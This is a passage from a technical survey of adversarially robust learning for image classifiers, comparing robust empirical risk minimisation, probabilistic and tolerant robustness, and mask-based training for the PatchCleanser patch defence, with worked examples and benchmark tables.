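Effectively setting ρ* to zero gives a result about RERM. A classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set has a failure rate of at most OPT + ε at level ρ on new inputs, whatever the distribution over perturbations. This requires a sample size of order VC(H)/(ρ²ε²), again up to logarithmic factors. RERM's failure in the previous section, on 300 inputs with enormous perturbation sets, was therefore only on rare perturbations. All these positive results hold for unrealisable data, where no classifier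 is perfect.

### Random disturbance and deliberate attack

Probabilistic robustness suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise or changes in lighting. Raman and colleagues describe a lazy adversary, which draws a perturbation at random instead of searching for a bad one. The assumed distribution of perturbations must still be roughly accurate. For example, if the copy of P1 at 0 is drawn with probability 1/2 instead of 1/5, ERM's threshold fails on P1 at ρ = 1/5.

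An attacker who searches for a bad copy finds it however rare it is. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes that such a search typically takes a carefully designed algorithm, often with access to the model's gradients. But an attacker without such an algorithm or gradient access can try random copies repeatedly. With ERM's threshold, a random copy of P1 succeeds 20% of the time, and at least one of ten random copies succeeds 89% of the time. PatchCleanser's proof also requires the classifier to be correct on every pair of masks, so a mistake on one of the 666 pairs removes an image's certificate.

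Robey and colleagues' experiments show how far the two goals can diverge. Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the fraction ρ with the highest loss. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and the third column uses ρ = 1%.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Images correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
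|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Randomly perturbed copies | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial training | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their method does best against random perturbations and worst against an attacker. Training on randomly perturbed copies gained almost nothing on either count.

Later comparisons are less favourable to methods designed for probabilistic robustness. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 229 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than these methods did, and it also improved worst-case robustness. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on clean images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. Clean accuracy may explain part of the disagreement with Robey and colleagues.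 In the table above, adversarial training retains about 98% of its clean accuracy under random perturbations and the probabilistic method retains about 94%, but the probabilistic method's clean accuracy is almost ten points higher.

A more recent method, from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), combines the two approaches. It generates several adversarial copies of each image and gives less weight to those with a higher loss. If two copies have losses of 1 and 3 and the method's scaling constant is 1, their weights are 88% and 12%. These weights consistently improved probabilistic robustness in the paper's experiments. The reweighting algorithm of Feige and colleagues gives more weight to copies with a higher loss, because it targets the worst copy.

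### Tolerance

An attack radius is usually a round number that somebody chose, and few people would insist on 0.031 over 0.030. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, build this indifference into the goal. The adversary can move an input by up to r, but the benchmark is the best classifier in H for the larger radius (1 + γ)r. If R_s denotes robust error at radius s, the learner's classifier ĥ must satisfy

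$$R_r(\hat h)\ \le\ \min_{h\in H}R_{(1+\gamma)r}(h)+\varepsilon.$$

Unlike probabilistic robustness, this approach still protects against an attacker who searches every point within r. However, the benchmark is weaker because the lowest robust error can rise steeply with the radius, as it did for the digits 1, 4 and 7.

Ashtiani and colleagues use tolerance to analyse a popular technique called perturb-and-smooth. It moves each training example to a random point within (1 + γ)r of its original position and runs an ordinary learner once on the moved points. To classify a new input, it takes the majority label that the resulting classifier gives to points within γr of that input.

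Without tolerance, this can fail even when OPT is zero. Suppose half the inputs are at −1 with a positive label and half are at 1 with a negative label. The adversary can move each input by any distance less than 1, and H contains thresholds that label everything below them positive. Only a threshold at exactly 0 is perfectly robust. The moved positive training points fall at random between −2 and 0, the moved negative ones fall at random between 0 and 2, and the learner may return any threshold in the gap between the two groups. The midpoint of the gap, for example, has zero probability of being exactly 0. A threshold at 0.001 lets the adversary move the negative example to 0.0005, so the robust error is 50%. More data narrows the gap but does not reduce this error.

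Smoothing does not help either, because the majority label around a point changes exactly at the original threshold. A learner that always chose 0 when it could would succeed, but the method does not require this.

If the adversary instead moves inputs by less than 0.9 and the benchmark radius stays at 1, any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 is perfectly robust. With 100 examples of each label, there is about a 99% chance that both groups have a moved point within 0.1 of zero, in which case every threshold in the gap between the groups is perfectly robust.

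The general proof compares volumes. In d dimensions, a ball of radius γr has (γ/(1 + γ))^d times the volume of a ball of radius (1 + γ)r. If the trained classifier errs on less than a third of that fraction of the large ball around an example, it errs on less than a third of any small ball inside. The majority label over the small ball around any point within r of the example is therefore correct.

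The ordinary learner must therefore reach a very low average error on the moved points, which multiplies the sample size by about (1 + 1/γ)^d. With γ = 0.1, this factor is 121 in two dimensions and has 3,200 digits for CIFAR-10 images. The guarantee also requires a classifier in H that is perfectly robust at the larger radius, so it does not cover unrealisable data. Without such a classifier, the average error may never get low enough for the volume argument to work, and the ERM step again counts misclassified copies.

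Ashtiani and colleagues also give a more complicated learner that does cover unrealisable data. As in the previous section, it removes the failures and then boosts, but it uses the larger radius and smooths the final vote. The sample size it needs grows only in proportion to d·log(1 + 1/γ).

### Simpler tolerant learners

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a learner that calls RERM only once. For realisable data, the learner runs RERM at the larger radius, then smooths the result as before. For unrealisable data, it first lays a grid that puts every input within γr of a grid point. It then runs RERM using only the grid points within (1 + γ)r of each example, and gives each new input the label of its nearest grid point.

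Suppose an example is at 0 on a line, r is 1, γ is 0.1 and the grid points are 0.2 apart. RERM checks the 11 grid points from −1 to 1. If the adversary moves the example to 0.97, the learner uses the label of the grid point at 1, which RERM has checked. In general, if a point is within r of an example, its nearest grid point is within (1 + γ)r of that example, so the final classifier can fail only on examples where the RERM classifier failed at a grid point.

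The grid reduces infinitely many perturbations to a finite number k, and the sample size grows with log k. For CIFAR-10 images with γ = 0.1, the natural log of the bound on k is about 17,600. Ordinary ERM on the same grid points would reintroduce the factor of k in robust error, so the learner needs RERM when OPT is above zero.

The 2026 bounds from Montasser and from *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* don't require tolerance, and their sample sizes don't grow with d, but their learners call RERM many times.

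Ashtiani and colleagues construct classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of H, can learn even with tolerance. Their own learners leave H only by slightly smoothing one of its members. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* shows that a proper learner is enough for regular classes, in which every point lies in a ball of some fixed size throughout which the classifier assigns the same label. For these classes, running RERM on slightly enlarged perturbation sets works, including on unrealisable data.

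### The targets compared

The last column concerns a single ERM run on augmented data.

| Target | What the learner aims to guarantee | Suitable adversary | Can one ERM run meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error | Few examples with any wrong version | Searches after seeing each input | If OPT is zero; otherwise up to k times OPT |
| Worst-case error over transformations | Low error under every transformation | Picks one transformation in advance | If OPT is zero; otherwise up to \|𝒯\| times the minimum |
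| Number of transformations with low error | Low error under as many as possible | None in particular; the relevant transformations are unknown | Sometimes |
| Worst-case regret | Error close to the best achievable under each transformation | None; environments differ in difficulty | Sometimes; repeated ERM can |
| Probabilistic robustness | Few examples with more than a share ρ of wrong versions | Draws perturbations at random | Sometimes; failure rate at most OPT/ρ in training |
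| Tolerant robustness | Robust error at radius r close to the best at (1 + γ)r | Searches within r | With smoothing, if a perfect classifier exists at the larger radius |
| Average error over copies | Few wrong copies in total | Draws one copy at random | Yes |

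## Whether the failure occurs in trained neural networks

No published study appears to have shown that ERM on perturbed copies fails in this way for a trained neural network. Three findings together would be good evidence, and no study seems to report all of them:

- After training on the copies, the network still has robust error on its own training images. If it gets every copy right, counting copies instead of images has done no harm.
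- Its failures are shallow and spread over many images, so a typical failed image has only a few wrong copies.
- Robust error on the training images falls when training targets the worst copy of each image and nothing else changes.

The total number of wrong copies also matters. In the ten-example case, the better threshold got five copies wrong and the worse one got four. If training on the worst copies lowers a network's robust error but raises its number of wrong copies, the two objectives favour different networks. If both numbers fall, the first network did not have the fewest possible wrong copies, so the training procedure is at fault rather than the objective.

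### Random masks against worst-case masks

The closest experiment is in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, which keeps PatchCleanser's defence and changes only the masks used in training. Its method, Greedy Cutout, replaces PatchCleanser's two randomly placed masks with a pair of the defence's own masks that gives the current network a high loss.

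The defence's 36 masks measure 69 by 69 pixels here, and their 666 pairs are too many to check at every training step. The basic version of Greedy Cutout tries each mask alone and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then tries adding each of the other 35 and keeps the pair with the highest loss, which takes 71 runs of the network instead of 666. It can miss a pair whose masks raise the loss only when applied together.

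The main version needs only 26 runs. It first tries nine larger masks of 100 by 100 pixels, then the four small masks that fit inside the worst of them. A second round finds the second mask the same way. The network then trains on two copies of the image, one with a pair of large masks and one with a pair of small ones.

The experiment used three kinds of network, each pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the training set). The table gives certified accuracy (%) for two of them with the 36-mask defence. Patches cover 3% of the image for ImageNette and ImageNet and 2.4% for the other datasets. "Original" means PatchCleanser's random masks, and "random" means random pairs from the large and small masks that Greedy Cutout uses. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

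| Test images | ResNet, original | ResNet, random | ResNet, greedy | Transformer, original | Transformer, random | Transformer, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 93.9 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet | 50.9 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 74.5 |
| SVHN | 55.5 | 56.7 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 76.8 |

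Greedy Cutout did best in every row. On the third network, the convolutional ConvNeXt, it beat random pairs by 1.0 point on ImageNette, 4.9 on ImageNet and 5.4 on CIFAR-10. Random pairs from the defence's masks did about as well as PatchCleanser's original masks, so the gain comes from how Greedy Cutout selects the pairs, not from the shape of the masks.

The comparison between random and greedy pairs is close to the one we want, because both use the same masks, number of copies per image and number of epochs, although the greedy search takes more computation. Networks trained on random pairs have 1.1 to 1.5 times the robust error of those trained on greedy pairs. The theoretical limit is a factor of 666, but a ratio that large could not occur here. Even the transformer trained with Greedy Cutout on CIFAR-10 has a robust error of 8%, and the maximum possible error, 100%, is only 12.5 times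 as high.

The advantage tends to grow with patch size. For the transformer on ImageNet, Greedy Cutout beats the original masks by 0.4 points when the patch covers 1% of the image, 1.9 points at 2% and 4.2 points at 3%. At 3%, it also lowers the defence's accuracy on clean images from 83.1% to 82.0%. A learner that gets some easy copies wrong in order to get harder ones right might show this pattern, as might one that sees fewer normal-looking images.

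All these figures are for test images. The study does not report robust error on the training images or the number of wrong pairs per failed image, so two of the three findings are missing and the third is available only for new inputs. Measuring the missing quantities would not take much computation. Checking all 666 pairs on each of ImageNette's 9,469 training images takes 6.3 million classifications, and doing the same for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes 33.3 million.

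### Later comparisons

A later comparison found a much smaller advantage for worst-case masks. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) adapted PatchCleanser to the harder task of naming every object in a photograph. They fine-tuned a transformer on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, and measured certified average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false reports.

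Fine-tuning with either random or greedy masks raised this score by six to seven points. Greedy masks beat random ones by almost one point. But the random masks could each cover a quarter of the image, far more than the defence's small masks, so the two methods differed in mask size as well as mask selection.

Saxena and colleagues changed the weights of the copies by hand. When training on road signs, they drew random pairs of the defence's masks, but half the time they took the first mask from the 16 in the interior of the grid. Each interior mask was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to come first as in a uniform draw. This resembles the reweighting of Feige and colleagues, except that the weights are the same for every sign and never change. The experiment can't show whether the extra weight helped, because they compared only against networks trained without masks and trained each network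 once.

The paper offers a hint about depth. After the new training, a single mask over the centre of a sign no longer caused the very high error rates seen before, but the smaller network still misclassified 46.5% of test signs under at least one pair of masks. Many of these failures must therefore need two masks together. This would be consistent with shallow failures, but the paper does not count the pairs that caused errors.

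Other recent work has kept the random masks. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers for CertMask the same way PatchCleanser's were, so their results don't show whether training on random or worst-case copies works better.

### Harder examples may teach more

Greedy Cutout could help even if a perfectly robust network exists and both objectives have the same solution. In ten epochs, training with random masks shows the network only about ten of the 666 small-mask pairs for each image. If just one pair fools the network, that pair has about a 1.5% chance of appearing during training. The network already classifies most random copies correctly and confidently, so they barely change its parameters. Greedy Cutout searches for copies with high loss, so the network trains for the same ten epochs on copies from which it can learn more.

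If this explanation is right, enough training on random masks might close the gap. The study does not test this. Jacob and colleagues stopped fine-tuning after five epochs because they found that continuing led to overfitting.

One comparison in the mask study supports the idea that models learn more from hard copies. When the defence used small masks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained on random pairs of large masks, which the defence never uses, had a certified accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 73.8% for one trained on random pairs of the small masks. Neither method searches for the worst copy, so the change from a sum to a maximum cannot explain the gain, but the greater difficulty of the large masks can. On ImageNet, however, the two methods were almost equal.

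Results from an exhaustive search for the worst small-mask pair add to the doubt. This search follows the worst-case objective more closely than the greedy search, but its results were no better overall. For the ResNet, the two searches gave results within a point of each other on every dataset tested with both. For the transformer, exhaustive search gave 89.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.8% and 74.3% for the basic greedy search with small masks. These are test results, so the exhaustive search may still have achieved lower robust error on the training images.

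How difficult a mask is for the network also depends on more than how much of the object it hides. The study tried placing masks over the region that mattered most to the network's prediction, according to a standard method for explaining image classifiers. This gave the ResNet a certified accuracy of 79.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.1% for random pairs and 84.3% for Greedy Cutout. On SVHN, it did slightly worse than random pairs. The study suggests that the long artificial edges masks add to an image can mislead a network even where the masks hide little of the object.

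Given these results, at least part of the gain probably comes from better use of training time. It is still unclear whether the choice of objective adds anything.

### What a large network can fit

If large networks can fit anything, using one solves the problem only when the only cause is a weak H, as in the variant of the ten-example case with no shared point.

Making the network larger does not help when examples with different labels share a perturbed copy. In the original version, a network of any size must give the same answer for the four positive and five negative copies at 0.

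Networks usually train on cross-entropy, a smooth loss equal to −ln q when the network gives the correct label a probability of q. If it gives "positive" a probability of p at 0, the nine copies there have a total loss of

$$-4\ln p-5\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative is −4/p + 5/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 4/9. This is below 1/2, so the network predicts "negative" and fails on P1 to P4, as ERM does. In general, the best p at any point is the share of copies there that are positive. So an unrestricted network trained to the minimum predicts the majority label at every shared point.

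In this example, the loss only slightly favors the majority label. It is 6.18 at p = 4/9 and 6.24 at p = 1/2, so a small imperfection in training could lead the network to give either answer. The loss favors the majority more strongly for X and Y, the two undeserving employees, where each of the ten contested totals has two copies labelled "no" and one labelled "yes". The best probability of "yes" is 1/3, and moving it to 1/2 raises the loss by about 9%. A network that minimizes the loss therefore answers "no" at all ten totals, as ERM does.

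Using only the highest loss among each example's copies changes both answers. In the ten-example case, a sufficiently flexible network can make the loss at the other points as small as it likes. At 0, each of P1 to P4 then counts once and so does N5, which gives

$$-4\ln p-\ln(1-p).$$

The minimum is at p = 4/5, so the network answers "positive" and fails only on N5. For X and Y, the same calculation gives "yes" a probability of 10/12 at every contested total. Only X and Y can gain an undeserved result.

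A large enough network could memorise all the masked training copies, but this would not help it classify new images that look alike once a mask hides the part that distinguishes them.

An invented example shows how counting errors by copy rather than by image could go wrong. Suppose 100 road signs of two types look the same when their symbols are hidden. Ninety have a large symbol that only two pairs of masks hide, and ten have a small one that 138 pairs hide. The small symbols then account for 1,380 of the ambiguous copies and the large ones for 180. A network that minimises errors over copies gives every ambiguous copy the label of the small-symbol type, so it fails on 90 signs, whereas choosing the other label would fail on only ten. Whether real images contain imbalances like this is unknown, but counting the mask pairs that cause errors on each image would help to find them.

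### Harm from small samples

Too little data can also cause poor robust accuracy, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang found in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2023) that adversarial training on a small sample can give a higher robust error than training without perturbations.

In their theoretical example, each input has d numbers. The first is r/2 for positive examples and −r/2 for negative ones, and the others are random noise. The adversary can change only the first number, and by less than r/2, so its sign always matches the label. A linear classifier that uses only this number is therefore perfectly robust. There are no wrong labels or shared perturbations, and H contains this classifier, so OPT is zero.

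When there are fewer training examples than noisy numbers, some linear classifier also fits the training labels using only the noise. Clarysse and colleagues study the linear classifier that gradient descent approaches, which is the one with the largest margin on the training set. Adversarial training with radius ε has the same effect as moving the first number of every training example towards zero by ε. The ratio of the weight on this number to each weight on the noise is then proportional to r − 2ε.

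With r = 12 and ε = 4, adversarial training gives the useful number only a third as much weight, relative to the noise, as ordinary training does. The classifier reacts less to the attack but makes many more mistakes on unaltered inputs. With 1,000 numbers per input, 50 training examples and a test adversary of the same radius, the paper's formula gives a typical robust error of under 1% after ordinary training and about 18% after adversarial training. When there are fewer examples than noisy numbers, any increase in the training radius raises the robust error.

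Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. They pasted pictures of land and water birds onto random backgrounds and let the adversary brighten or darken the bird. With 20 training images and training stopped at the epoch that did best on held-out data, average robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. With larger samples, adversarial training did better. When the adversary blurred the bird instead, adversarial training hurt with 20 images and helped with 50.

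They also used black masks of two by two pixels on subsets of CIFAR-10. With 500 training images, 50 from each class, searching more thoroughly for the worst mask position during training made the network less sensitive to masks. But its ordinary error increased by more than its sensitivity fell, so its robust error rose. Training on harder masks therefore does not always reduce robust error. Greedy Cutout achieved its gains with much larger training sets and networks already trained on ImageNet.

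Unrealisability cannot explain the result for linear classifiers, because a perfect linear classifier exists and the trained one withstands every perturbation of its training examples. Counting copies cannot explain it either, because adversarial training already uses the worst perturbation of each example. Additional examples also reduce this harm, whereas in the ten-example case they make ERM more likely to choose the wrong threshold.

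The harm also depends on the kind of attack. It occurs with perturbations that remove information about the object, such as masks, blur and poor lighting. For L2 and L∞ perturbations of the bird images, adversarial training improved robust accuracy even with few examples.

### Retraining a network thousands of times

Ahmadi and colleagues describe their remedy as a theoretical proof of concept and do not recommend it for neural networks, which they say may not benefit from boosting because of their large capacity. In their algorithm, if the first network fits every copy, the boosting weights never change and later rounds have no errors to correct, which may explain why boosting would not help.

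If the network does leave errors, the guarantee takes a great deal of computation. PatchCleanser's masks at ε = 0.1 need about 20,800 training runs, which would take a single machine 2.4 years at one hour per run, and ImageNet runs would probably take longer. Accepting ε = 0.3, which adds 30 percentage points to the bound on robust error, still requires about 2,300 runs.

In each round, the algorithm also has to check which copies the new network gets wrong, so that it can update their weights. The study of Greedy Cutout gives no ImageNet results for exhaustive search over the 666 pairs, citing limited computing resources. That search requires a similar check in each of ten epochs, while the algorithm would need one after each of its 20,800 runs.

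The majority vote would also take a lot of time and storage to use. PatchCleanser takes two thirds of a second to defend an image with one network, and would take nearly four hours with 20,800 networks of similar speed. Storing that many networks of the size Saxena and colleagues used, with 23.6 million parameters each, would take about two terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer rounds may be enough in practice. In the ten-example case with a large step size, the vote was correct after three rounds. An experiment could therefore run a few rounds and measure robust error on the training images after each one.

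Searching for bad copies within a single training run takes much less compute. If a backward pass through the network takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, training on two random copies of an image takes as much as six forward passes. Greedy Cutout requires 26 more forward passes, so each step takes about five times as much compute. The result is one network that runs no slower than before.
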